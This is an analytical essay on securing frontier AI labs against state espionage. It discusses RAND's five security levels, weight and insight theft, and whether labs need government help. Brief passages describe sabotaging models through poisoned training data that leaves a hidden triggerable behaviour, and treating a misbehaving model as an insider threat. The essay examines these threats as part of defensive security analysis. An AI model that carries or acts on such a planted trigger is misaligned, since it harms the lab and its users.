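# What private spending cannot buy in securing AI labs against state attackers

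## What it means to protect an AI lab from a state

A frontier AI lab, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, is a company that develops the most capable AI models of its time. These labs have things that foreign governments want, and the strongest of those governments have intelligence services with decades of practice at taking what they want. The labs defend themselves much as other technology firms do, by hiring security engineers, buying equipment and limiting who can touch what. People who study the problem disagree about whether any amount of such spending would be enough. Some hold that labs cannot buy all the protection they need, because only a government can clear people and buildings for secret work, share classified intelligence about attackers, run counterintelligence (finding, watching and stopping foreign spies), vouch for hardware or use coercive legal powers. Others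 reply that labs can buy close substitutes, or that the state would be a poor or costly supplier. The dispute affects how to read estimates of the labs' shortfall in dollars, which can count only protection that is for sale.

Most of the labs and most of the public evidence are American, so the government in question is usually that of the United States.

### What there is to steal or spoil

The most obvious target is the file containing a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model. Whoever copies them has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains their appeal by comparing costs. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, not counting the research behind them. A thief who has the finished weights avoids these costs. The thief still needs to know the model's architecture, which the weights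 may reveal, and needs computers to run the model, at a 2024 cost of less than half a cent for about 750 words. The thief can also remove the developer's safety training, as Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights.

In a statement on models whose weights anyone can download, Anthropic worries that China could use them for People's Liberation Army drones and Ministry of State Security surveillance. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it is not a neutral source. There is better evidence of demand for such models. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI warned that China-based AI companies were systematically extracting the capabilities of American frontier models. The method was distillation, which means collecting a model's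 outputs in bulk and training another model on them.

Attackers still have reason to steal weights, even though distillation needs no break-in. Distillation yields only an imitation, and it works only on models that outsiders can query. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from mid-2026, argues that the most capable and dangerous models are probably the ones that companies use only internally, some without any safeguards. A foreign intelligence service has to break into the company to get those models.

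State attackers can also steal algorithmic insights, the know-how behind a model, which sits in code, in documents and in people's heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel to the earlier study, reports that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Stolen weights give the thief one working model straight away, while a stolen insight takes longer to be useful but can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. A major state may well have all of these, and to such a state some insights are worth more than any single model.

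Insights are also harder to guard than weights. Frontier weights take up terabytes, so a lab can limit how fast data leaves the building and notice when too much of it does. Those measures don't work on an idea short enough to explain in a conversation. Participants in RAND's workshop said that even the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design underlying today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

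An attacker may also prefer to sabotage a model rather than steal it. Poisoned training data can leave a hidden behaviour for the attacker to trigger later, or make a model slightly worse in ways that waste months of work. Thiergart argues that this threat would remain even if China caught up with the United States and had little left to steal. Once AI systems do much of the research that produces the next AI systems, progress may compound so quickly that a lab set back by a few weeks never recovers the lead. This is a forecast, and nobody knows how large the effect would be, but it shapes current planning. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) takes a lab approaching fully automated AI research as its main case. The draft standard aims to keep the lab's critical assets secret, unaltered and available, and it treats a misbehaving model as an insider (someone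 with legitimate access who steals or sabotages).

### The five security levels

RAND sorts protection into five security levels, SL1 to SL5, and defines each by the attacker it should stop. The attackers are as follows.

| Level | Attacker | People and time | Budget for the operation | What else the attacker has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs; untargeted attacks | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing prepared |
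| SL2 | Professional hackers trying their luck | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten people, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure or, for insiders, legitimate access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications |
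| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, years | Up to $1 billion | The same kinds of state resources, with infrastructure and access built over decades |

RAND sets a benchmark for each level, listing the measures a system at that level would need at a minimum. The lists are cumulative. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight. At SL5, the weights must be kept on a network with no outside connection, except where the model is in production use, and must have protection equivalent to what the US government requires for its most sensitive secrets.

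RAND makes weaker claims at the top of its scale. It says a system at SL1 or SL3 "can likely thwart" its attacker, but only that a system at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of the operations aimed at it. The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed on the two lowest benchmarks and disagreed deeply on the two highest. Some thought the measures on the SL3 list would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The upper benchmarks are therefore a compromise between informed people who disagreed, and they don't have the precision of engineering tolerances.

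The line between SL3 and SL4 deserves as much attention as SL5, the level people tend to talk about. SL4 is the first level at which attackers have legal cover and can intercept communications, and RAND estimates that the top states can each run more than 100 operations of that size a year. Of the 38 ways to steal weights in RAND's catalogue, eight are probably out of reach for attackers up to the SL3 class but feasible for states. A lab that stops at SL3 is therefore exposed to the routine operations of foreign intelligence services as well as their rare, most sophisticated ones.

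### How much of the strongest attacker is money

The SL5 attacker has the equivalent of about 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years with up to $1 billion. Spread over 1,000 people and four years, $1 billion is $250,000 per person per year, roughly the cost of employing a skilled engineer, so the budget roughly covers the staff. Beyond what that money buys, the attacker also has unpublished techniques, footholds in other people's networks, legal cover, and the ability to intercept communications.

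Those assets also make the budget a poor guide to the attacker's strength. Security analysts often estimate how safe a system is by pricing an attack on it, such as $500,000 for a usable flaw in the Chrome browser. RAND warns that this is misleading when the attacker is a state. A state has already paid to find the flaw and will use it in many operations, so attacking one more target costs it far less than the quoted price.

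A sum of $1 billion is not large relative to the labs' resources. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, and $1 billion is about 0.12% of that. A valuation is not cash, but a company of that size can raise $1 billion, though it cannot use the money to buy two decades of access to foreign telephone networks.

A lab may be able to defend against a state attacker without having the same access itself. If the weights never touch an outside network, an intelligence service that can intercept internet traffic gains little from doing so, and the lab has weakened a state power by private means. People disagree about how far such measures can go. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that achieving all of its measures would "likely" take help from the national security community. RAND consulted widely, but its judgement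 leaves open which measures need that help and why.

### Where the labs stand

No lab publishes a rating of itself on RAND's scale that outsiders can check, so estimates come from people with incomplete information. In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group called the SL5 Task Force, said her impression was that most frontier labs were at the end of SL2 and moving toward SL3. She thought a few had begun work on parts of SL4 and some were much further down.

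By mid-2026 *Closing the AI Security Gap* described the labs as broadly equivalent to SL3. Anthropic had some measures that belong to SL4, such as allowing only approved programs to run. It had also limited the rate at which data could leave its network, though it did so in software and the SL4 benchmark requires hardware. The essay also lists lapses at Anthropic that look bad for a company at any level, none of which required a foreign intelligence service. In March 2026 a misconfigured publishing system revealed the existence of an unreleased model, Mythos Preview, and the source code of the company's programming tool became public by mistake. In April an unauthorised group reportedly reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access.

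The latest estimate dates from 4 December 2026, when the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the same rating, while *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) places both below level 3. On either rating, both labs fall short of what RAND thinks would stop a standard state operation. Four days before the Financial Times report, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model, partly to improve the security of its weights. Amodei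 said no specific incident had prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

The estimates of "SL2 going on SL3" and "SL3 or just under" are eighteen months apart. Different people made them from different information, so they are weak evidence of how fast the labs are improving, but they roughly agree on where the labs stand. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology expects that on the current path labs will automate AI research before they reach SL5, the top of the scale.

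### Four senses of "cannot be bought"

The protection gap is the difference between the security a lab has and the security it would need against a state. People who say that money cannot close this gap may mean any of four things, each with different remedies.

- The law reserves the thing to the state. A company that suspects a foreign intelligence officer of recruiting its staff may not tap the officer's phone.
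- A firm can get the thing only through a relationship with the state. Government vetting of a lab's engineers may require a classified contract.
- The thing is for sale, but slow to arrive. AI chips with stronger built-in security take years to develop.
- The thing is for sale, but at a price that no firm has reason to pay. A set of data centres built to SL5 would cost tens of billions of dollars.

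An input is state-only if the law reserves it to the state or if a firm can get it only through a relationship with the state. One way to sort the cases is to imagine that a lab has unlimited money and time, but that no government will grant it anything or do anything for it. Any input the lab would still lack is state-only.

By this test, secure chips are something private spending can buy. Thiergart and colleagues urge labs to approach chip makers while designs are still open, because a customer cannot influence a finished product. That timing is a serious constraint for a task force that wants SL5 within reach by 2028 or 2029, but a lab can address it by ordering early, without asking a government.

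The price of the data centres comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), which proposed a national programme to reach SL5. IFP argues that firms will not pay because a backdoor planted by a foreign power for use in wartime does not hurt a company's peacetime profits, and a lab that spends heavily on security will fall behind rivals that do not. A subsidy, or a rule that bound every lab, could change those incentives. Either would require government action, but the government would supply only money or pressure, and contractors would still build the data centres. IFP's plan also has intelligence agencies handle counterintelligence for the sites, so the same building can require both more money than a lab will spend and help that only a state can provide.

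RAND's remark that SL5 is "currently not possible" combines several of these senses. One reason was that many of the required measures had yet to be developed, which would take time and research money. Another was that labs would probably need help from the national security community. The remark is therefore not proof that labs need the government.

Which inputs count as state-only can also change. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is good enough for SL5, and they mention classified contracts and new legislation as ways to get labs the checks they lack. If Congress let companies order government-grade background checks for a fee, labs could buy that kind of vetting.

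## The case that only the state can supply what is missing

People who think labs need the government argue that foreign intelligence services have powers a lab lacks and can't make up for by spending more. Such a service can recruit a lab's staff or tamper with equipment on its way to the building, and its own government protects it from prosecution. The lab can hire engineers, buy equipment and go to court.

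### How far the claim goes

Most versions of this argument go back to one sentence in RAND's 2024 report: "Realizing all SL5 measures will likely require assistance from the national security community." That would be true even if labs needed help with only one measure. RAND limited the study to what labs can do themselves and left out government action.

RAND's list gives some idea of which measures might need that help. The SL5 benchmark adds 17 measures to those of the lower levels. Most are engineering or internal rules, such as a fully isolated network, formal verification of key hardware and supervised access for everyone. Only one refers to a government regime, the rules for Top Secret and compartmented information, and even there RAND asks for "equivalent" protection, which leaves room for a private version.

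Some later writers make a weaker claim. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for new AI institutions, suggests that companies may in time need "advice and support" from intelligence agencies, especially at the highest end of SL4 and SL5. In their study of algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that the two highest levels "might" require support from the national security community. At their top level, staff need security clearances "or an equivalent verification process".

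*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda for the whole field by authors at RAND, the security company Irregular and elsewhere, goes much further and says that only the government has the "unique authorities and capabilities" that SL5 requires. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, uses nearly the same phrase but mostly proposes voluntary guidance and threat briefings.

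These sources are not independent. Sella Nevo was first author of RAND's 2024 report and co-authored both the algorithmic insights study and the field-wide agenda. The study and the agenda were both published in July 2026 and share three authors, yet one uses "might" where the other uses "only". The difference probably reflects who drafted which passage, and suggests that even people who work closely on the question have not settled how strong the claim should be.

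### What the state would bring

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case most forcefully in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He believes labs could probably withstand ordinary economic espionage if they adopted the habits of quantitative trading firms, which keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. But he worries that China will make the labs its top priority and assign billions of dollars and thousands of people to stealing their secrets. Security against that, he writes, "will only be possible with government help".

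Aschenbrenner argues that a government can vet employees intensively and threaten leakers with prison. It has experience guarding military sites, and agencies such as the NSA understand state attacks in a way he thinks no company does. He expects researchers to end up working under constant monitoring in SCIFs (rooms built and accredited for the most sensitive classified information), while the NSA keeps attacking their systems to find weak points. He also cites an unnamed security expert, who thought that even after an all-out private effort, China could probably still steal the weights if that were its first priority, and that only something close to a government project would bring the chance below 10%.

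A lab could supply some of what is on his list itself. Only a state can imprison people, but a lab can hire guards and former NSA staff. His example of private failure is Microsoft, which state hackers have broken into repeatedly, and it shows that a very rich company can lose to a state. But the Russian hackers he mentions took executives' emails, and an email system connected to the internet is very different from an SL5 site. The example is therefore weak evidence about how a company would do if it made a serious effort to keep states out.

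Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, reaches a similar conclusion, although he is a political scientist who has written at length about the harms of excessive government secrecy. He was responding to a proposal by Anthropic's Dario Amodei for mandatory transparency. Arnold would leave low-risk models alone. For models of intermediate risk, he would require safety evaluations and have the state enforce secrecy for their weights and algorithms. For high-risk models, he wants government-audited data centres, federal vetting and clearance of staff, and a new classification system that treats the models and the methods for building them as state secrets. He does not think this requires a full Manhattan Project.

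Some of Arnold's evidence supports a weaker conclusion than his. He cites a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI that describes attacks able to paralyse a data centre for less than $20,000. A criminal gang could afford that, so a lab open to such an attack has an ordinary security problem that it can fix itself. His point about spies is better, because a lab can watch its own staff but not the foreign intelligence officers who approach them. The FBI has arrested people for stealing AI secrets, but only after the theft, and Arnold wants the state to stop spies before they get in.

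The most detailed plan is Sella Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), written for the Institute for Progress. Nevo asks the White House to coordinate work across the government over two to three years, so that the tools for SL5 are ready if the country needs them. Labs would not have to use them at once. The table sorts the plan's five areas by what the state would contribute.

| Area | What Nevo asks for | What the state contributes |
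|---|---|---|
| Software | The NSA and CISA pass on methods for auditing code; the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, develops tools to rewrite and verify it | Research money and some NSA technique |
| Hardware | Agencies release technology that resists tampering and fund more secure components; the Commerce Department maps the supply chain | Research money, and technology the government has kept to itself |
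| People | CISA and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency design screening for staff with sensitive access | Screening expertise, and possibly changes to employment law |
| Facilities | The Defense or Energy Department leads construction of government-owned SL5 data centres, after a feasibility study and small pilots | Tens of billions of dollars, and military protection |
| Joint operations | The NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems every quarter as an exercise; intelligence agencies collect and share warnings | Secret attack tools and secret intelligence |

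A rich enough foundation could pay for the software tools and much of the hardware research. The joint operations need the state if, as Nevo argues, commercial testers cannot replicate the techniques of a state's own hackers. A lab that relied on commercial testers would then never find out how it would fare against the attacker it fears most. Screening may also need the state, since some of the checks Nevo has in mind could require new law. The US already has a precedent in its screening rules for nuclear plant staff.

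### The evidence behind the field-wide agenda

The "more than 20" leaders and experts behind the agenda from Irregular and RAND were spread across three separate exercises, so it may be less of a consensus than that number suggests. Gekker and colleagues report five scoping interviews (from 30 invitations), a workshop with 14 participants, and sessions in which seven further experts estimated how much effort each project would take. At the workshop, people from industry, government and civil society rated the importance of possible projects from 1 to 5. The researchers then converted those ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 and averaged them.

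Public-private partnerships came sixth, with a score of 38.5. The exact rank means little, because if one of the 14 raters had given a 5 instead of a 4, the average would have risen by more than six points, and only 3.3 points separate sixth place from tenth. The project the participants rated was partnerships "for large investments in secure AI solutions", which is a question about money. They also gave high scores to a deterrence strategy and to intelligence sharing, and a lower one to government background checks. The claim that only the government can do the job comes from the experts who wrote the partnerships section afterwards, drawing on their own knowledge as well as the workshop. None of these ratings measured whether participants agreed with it.

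The authors disclose conflicts of interest. Two co-founded Irregular and hold equity in it. Irregular sells security testing and auditing to labs and governments, and several of the recommendations, including partnerships, could enlarge its market. Another author co-founded a start-up that makes tools for monitoring AI agents. RAND gave the disclosure to its independent reviewers and asked them to look for signs that the conflicts had influenced the work. The conflicts are a reason to be wary of the calls for more spending. They are less of a reason to doubt the claim that the government has unique powers, since a company that sells attack testing has little to gain from the idea that only the NSA can do it properly.

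Gekker and colleagues also estimate how long each level would take:

- about one year to reach SL3, through private investment;
- two to three years to reach SL4, also through private investment;
- at least five years to reach SL5, with active support from the national security community.

They show no calculation for these figures, which are therefore best read as informed guesses. By Thiergart's estimate, most labs were already nearing SL3 in May 2025, and by December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had still not clearly passed it. With the effort the labs have made so far, the first step has taken more than a year.

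In the SL4 estimate, advocates of government help concede that labs can protect themselves against routine state operations with their own money. If they are right, labs need the state only against the handful of operations that the most capable countries treat as top priorities, and Arnold's claim that companies cannot defend themselves against a determined state is too broad.

The five-year figure is older than the agenda. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, reported it from RAND's 2024 study, where it applied to work such as developing hardware that never lets decrypted weights leave it and building completely isolated networks. These are engineering projects, so anyone would need at least some of the five years, with or without a government's approval. Five years from 2024 would have been 2029, and five years from 2026 is 2031, so the expected finish has moved back two years in two years.

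### The argument in premises

Nobody in this group sets out the whole argument step by step. Assembled from their writings, it runs as follows.

1. At least one of the most capable states will make a frontier lab a top-priority target.
2. A lab needs SL5 protection to withstand an operation of that kind.
3. SL5 depends on certain inputs, among them deep vetting of staff, counterintelligence, secret intelligence about attackers, and hardware that someone trustworthy has checked.
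4. Only a government can grant, do or authorise at least one of these inputs.
5. Nothing that a lab can buy does the same job well enough.
6. Therefore private spending alone cannot bring a lab to SL5.

Anyone who wants the government to step in needs a further premise:

7. The government would supply the missing inputs well enough, and at a low enough cost in money, speed and freedom, to leave labs better off than they would be alone.

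Premise 1 is a forecast. Thiergart and colleagues support it by noting that, as labs approach automated AI research, the value of their best models comes increasingly from internal use and less from selling access to customers. A rival state would then have strong reasons to steal such a model or stop its owner from benefiting from it. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that there was no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. This is only slightly reassuring, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

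The meaning of "SL5" shifts between premises 2 and 3. RAND uses the term both for an outcome (the system holds against a top-priority state operation) and for a list of measures that might produce it. Premise 2 is true by definition if SL5 means the outcome, but premise 3 is about the list. The argument therefore works only if the list is roughly right, and the experts RAND consulted disagreed about that. It fails if SL3 measures are enough, as the optimists think, because labs can then do without the state. It also fails if no measures are enough, as the pessimists think, because government help will not get a lab to SL5 either.

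Premises 4 and 5 must also be true of the same input. Showing that only the state can issue clearances doesn't help if private vetting is a fair substitute, and showing that no private firm can match the NSA's attack tools doesn't help if a lab can be safe without them. One input that is necessary, available only from the state and impossible to replace would establish the conclusion. But it would show only that labs need the government for that input, which is a much weaker claim than that they need a government project.

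The next section tests premise 5 against the case for private substitutes, and the one after it tests premise 7. The sections on vetting, intelligence, coercive powers and hardware then test premises 4 and 5 for each input in turn.

### Unable or unwilling

Gekker and colleagues also argue that labs will not pay for SL5 even where they could, because each extra layer of protection costs much more than the last, while the benefit goes largely to the country and not to the company. Aschenbrenner makes the same argument and calls the problem a tragedy of the commons. A lab that slows its research by 10% for security loses ground to its American rivals. If every lab accepted the slowdown, the country would move at 90% of full speed and keep its lead, which he thinks is plainly better than moving at full speed and having everything stolen.

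This is sound economics, but it shows only that labs lack the incentive to secure themselves, not that they lack the authority. Suppose Congress gave a lab $30 billion for security and ordered all its competitors to meet the same standard. The lab could then build an isolated data centre and accept slower research without losing ground to less secure rivals. It still could not check job applicants against the intelligence agencies' files, or read a classified report on who was planning to recruit its engineers.

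Government help may not be enough on its own either. Even if the government gave every engineer at a lab a security clearance and briefed its executives weekly, the lab might still let people take sensitive work home because its competitors did.

The claim that only a government can do something is often combined with the claim that a government can do it on a larger scale. Gekker and colleagues begin their case for partnerships by citing the government's unique authorities, but their examples include isolated facilities and physical separation. A company can build both, and RAND's benchmark expects labs to have an isolated network. In the next sentence they say that firms cannot replicate what the government does "at scale", which sounds more like a point about size and cost. Of the five kinds of partnership they describe, research and financial partnerships supply money, and regulatory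 partnerships supply rules and incentives. Knowledge-sharing partnerships, in which government hackers test a lab's defences, come closest to supplying something that only a state has. Infrastructure partnerships are a mixed case, because a company can build a secure site but may need a government's permission to hold secrets there.

Nevo does the same with the secure data centre, which is "unlikely to happen without US government support". "Unlikely" suggests that firms have no reason to build it, rather than no power to. Arnold wants clearances and state secrecy, but then recommends the whole package as a "strategic co-investment" that would strengthen the labs financially.

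Only the estimate from Aschenbrenner's unnamed expert separates the two claims. The expert imagined a lab that had already made an all-out private effort. If China would still probably get the weights, the lab must lack something other than incentive. But this estimate is also the weakest evidence in the case, a second-hand guess from an anonymous source with no reasoning given. It is therefore unclear whether the missing thing is legal authority, secret knowledge, or more time and talent than any company could gather.

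Outsiders can check the reasons behind the argument about incentives, but the argument about authority has so far relied mostly on the word of people who may well know more than they can publish. The argument about authority still deserves consideration, because some of it follows directly from the law and secrecy would hide the best evidence for the rest.

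## The case that money buys close substitutes

An intelligence service consists mostly of trained people, the tools they use, and strict rules about secrecy. A company can hire those people when they leave government, pay engineers to write tools, and impose similar rules on its own staff. On this view, labs that still fall short lack the will to do these things or the time to finish them, and it is wrong to claim that nothing on the market does the state's job well enough.

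Much of the best evidence for this view comes from people who also want the government to help. Jeffrey Ladish worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish, 2024), a talk at an effective altruism conference, he said that protecting weights from states requires no new fundamental science and is "quite solvable", but he guessed it would take about a third of an AI company's budget. He thought existing incentives might get companies to SL3, and perhaps some to SL4, but were very unlikely to get any to SL5. Mehta reports that Anne Neuberger, who led intelligence operations at the NSA, said in December 2026 that the labs "could do a lot more" and that someone should make them.

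Ladish also described a case in which states bought from the private sector. The Israeli company NSO Group sold governments a tool that took over an iPhone by sending it a message, without the owner clicking on anything, and turned the phone into a remote microphone and camera. Private engineers can evidently do work of this quality. A lab can't order the same product, since NSO's customers are governments, but it can try to hire people with the same skills.

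### What the labs have bought

Labs have been hiring such people quickly. According to figures from the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, reported in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026), Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI hired 22 in 2026, up from nine in 2025, and the chip maker Nvidia hired 16. Most salaries were between $200,000 and $500,000, so the 71 people hired in 2026 cost the three companies roughly $14 million to $36 million a year, which is very little for firms of their size.

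OpenAI put Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, on its board in 2024. In August 2025 it named Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, head of corporate security. It has also hired from the CIA. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence community for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff. Its national security advisory council includes David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber, the NSA's former cybersecurity director.

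The companies have changed their buildings too. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, summarises a Financial Times investigation that found turnstiles and "tented spaces" at OpenAI, where private and public meeting rooms are in separate areas with different access rules. Other Meta employees cannot enter the Superintelligence Lab's building, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic planned further measures as early as October 2024. The list on its policy page (2026) includes regular sweeps for listening devices, several internal clearance levels, and fake model weights that reveal an intruder who accesses them.

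A firm can also buy outside expertise. Strider, a private intelligence company, searches public data for signs of state espionage and sells what it finds to businesses. How well such products replace secret intelligence is a separate question, as is how well a lab's own background checks replace the government's.

Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who runs a security consultancy, said that demand for people with relevant experience exceeds supply. Most of that experience comes from government service. Labs can outbid each other on salaries, but in the short run they are competing for people the state trained. Labs can also train their own people, but this takes longer. When Ladish was at Anthropic in 2022, its security team was two people working part time, and by early 2024 it had a few dozen.

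According to *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (虎嗅网, 2026), an article from a Chinese business site, OpenAI advertised for a senior investigator with at least eight years' experience, at a base salary of up to $500,000. In early 2024 it had asked for three years' experience in a similar role. The new post also required a US government security clearance, which only the government can grant, so the hiring was not a purely private matter. The requirement may just be a convenient sign that someone has passed a deep background check, in which case OpenAI is relying on the state's vetting instead of arranging its own.

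### Google after 2009

Google is the usual example of a company that rebuilt its defences after a state stole from it. In January 2010 its chief legal officer, David Drummond, announced on the company's blog that an attack from China had stolen intellectual property the previous month, and that at least 20 other large companies had been targets. Google then redesigned its internal network and called the new design BeyondCorp. The old design trusted anyone inside the corporate network, so an intruder could move around easily. BeyondCorp instead grants access based on who the user is and the state of the device, wherever the request comes from. Google later gave its employees physical security keys, and in 2018 it said it had had no confirmed takeovers of their work accounts since.

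Google's own engineers carried out the redesign over several years. It is good evidence that a rich company can close off a whole class of attack after a state has used it. But Google also asked for government help, and in February 2010 the Washington Post reported that the company was finalising an agreement with the NSA to analyse the attack. The new network did not stop insiders either. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with copying more than 500 confidential files about its AI infrastructure to a personal account.

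### What a few months of effort changed

Anthropic ran something close to a test of the "will and time" explanation in 2026. In April its security team began a company-wide effort to harden defences, which took priority over research where necessary. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Teams had to meet strict criteria before returning to normal work, and most had done so by early summer.

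By then Anthropic had reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It had also set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default and required internal services to verify each other's identity. None of these steps needs a government's permission. They resulted from Anthropic reassigning staff, which it says it did because its exposure was growing faster than its defences.

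Yet security reviews in December still rated the company at or just below SL3. The account of the effort is also Anthropic's own, and it includes little about how much harder the company became to rob. In October, outside testers got into Anthropic's internal Slack messages through flaws in other companies' software. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic both rely on Slack because nobody has time to find something better. That is a commentator's explanation, but it fits the view that labs are short of time.

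Anthropic's plans for stronger measures also point to a shortage of people and time. One project was to build a small model of how the company would work under extreme security, with isolated networks and tightly limited remote connections. The reason given in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) is that the company may at some point be a target of "the world's best-resourced attackers". In May, Anthropic moved the first phase's deadline from 15 May to 30 September to free resources for more basic improvements. It also said early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years.

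By 19 October Anthropic was more optimistic. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had built prototype environments and planned to run some models in isolation "in the near future". Most of the work had gone into measuring how much isolation would reduce productivity, and the company had not concentrated on the accompanying physical security. Running a finished model in isolation is also easier than isolating the researchers who build the next one, because they constantly need to change code, move data and compare results. The prototypes therefore show that a company's opinion of what is feasible can change within six months once it starts building, but not that a lab could do its research at SL5.

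Labs may still need these defences sooner than money can buy them. The roadmap's target is to complete "a strong majority" of the general security improvements, not all of them, by 1 July 2027. The same document treats it as plausible that AI systems could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, before that target date.

### What the labs' own policies concede

If money were enough, at least one lab would probably promise protection against top state attackers. METR, an AI evaluation organisation, compared developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that each includes a commitment to protect weights from increasingly sophisticated adversaries as models become more capable. These commitments to improve leave open whether a company can reach the top level of protection by itself.

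The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" across the industry once AI can automate research. The company writes that it "cannot commit to following" its industry recommendations "unilaterally". This looks like an admission that a lab cannot do the job alone, and it counts against the idea that private spending will solve the problem in practice.

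But the reason Anthropic gives is the same competitive pressure that Aschenbrenner describes. The company would prefer that third parties judge the safety arguments of all frontier developers, perhaps under national regulation. The government's role would be to bind every lab to the same rules. This reasoning does not imply that Anthropic needs a clearance, a secret briefing or a legal power to reach SL4.

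The recommended level also seems lower than the problem requires. Anthropic wants a strong argument that even teams backed by "top-tier states" could not cause catastrophic harm with stolen weights. It says this would likely mean about SL4, which is meant to stop only the routine operations of such states. Anthropic does not commit to SL5, so its policy is weak evidence about whether a company could reach it.

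Anthropic's promise for its current models is narrower still. It described the security part of its present standard, ASL-3, which it first applied in May 2025, as protection against non-state threats. That same month it widened the list of attackers the standard does not cover. It had excluded only "highly sophisticated" insiders working under a state's control, but now excluded all insiders whom a state had compromised, and sophisticated insiders generally. It argued that the dangers in question came mainly from large numbers of people misusing a model, so the few employees able to steal one made little difference to the risk. That may be right about biological weapons, but it leaves out much of what a foreign intelligence service would do.

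In August 2026 Anthropic went further and said that no frontier developer could currently keep out sophisticated insiders or states using chains of previously unknown software flaws. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the company's 186-page report, Anthropic included itself and expected the problem to get harder, partly because closing off other ways to extract a model's abilities makes stealing the weights more attractive. The statement doesn't settle whether labs can't buy the missing protection or just haven't bought it yet.

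### Skill and office

A former intelligence officer brings skills to a new employer, but not the legal powers and access to secrets that came with the old position. Lists of impressive hires tend to obscure this distinction.

| Task | What a former officer can bring | What stays with the state |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting recruitment by foreign spies | Knowledge of how spies approach people, and the ability to train staff | Surveillance of the spies themselves |
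| Investigating an employee | Skill in interviews, forensics and building a case | Search warrants, arrest and prosecution |
| Anticipating an attack | Experience of how foreign services have worked | Current secret reports on what they are planning |
| Testing defences | The ability to think and work like a state hacker | Unpublished flaws and access that the state has collected |
| Protecting a building | Experience of designing closed areas and finding listening devices | Approval to hold government secrets there |

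An officer who leaves for a private lab stops receiving new secrets. Under the executive order that governs classified information in the United States, a person can see such information only if an agency has found them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they need to know it for an authorised government purpose. Working for a private lab doesn't by itself create that need, even if the officer's clearance is still valid. Former officers must also still protect the secrets they remember. They can use their judgement to design a better defence, but they can't tell their new colleagues about a classified operation that inspired it.

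A lab that hires former officials also gains their contacts. A former NSA director can probably reach a senior official faster than a software engineer can, and may know which office to call, but the official still decides what to share. Hiring well may therefore help a lab get more from the state, but that hardly counts as replacing it.

In October 2026, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of planting a listening device in a company conference room, and the Justice Department alleged that he had been in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. A private team can search a room for such devices and examine the company's own records, but it cannot arrest a suspect.

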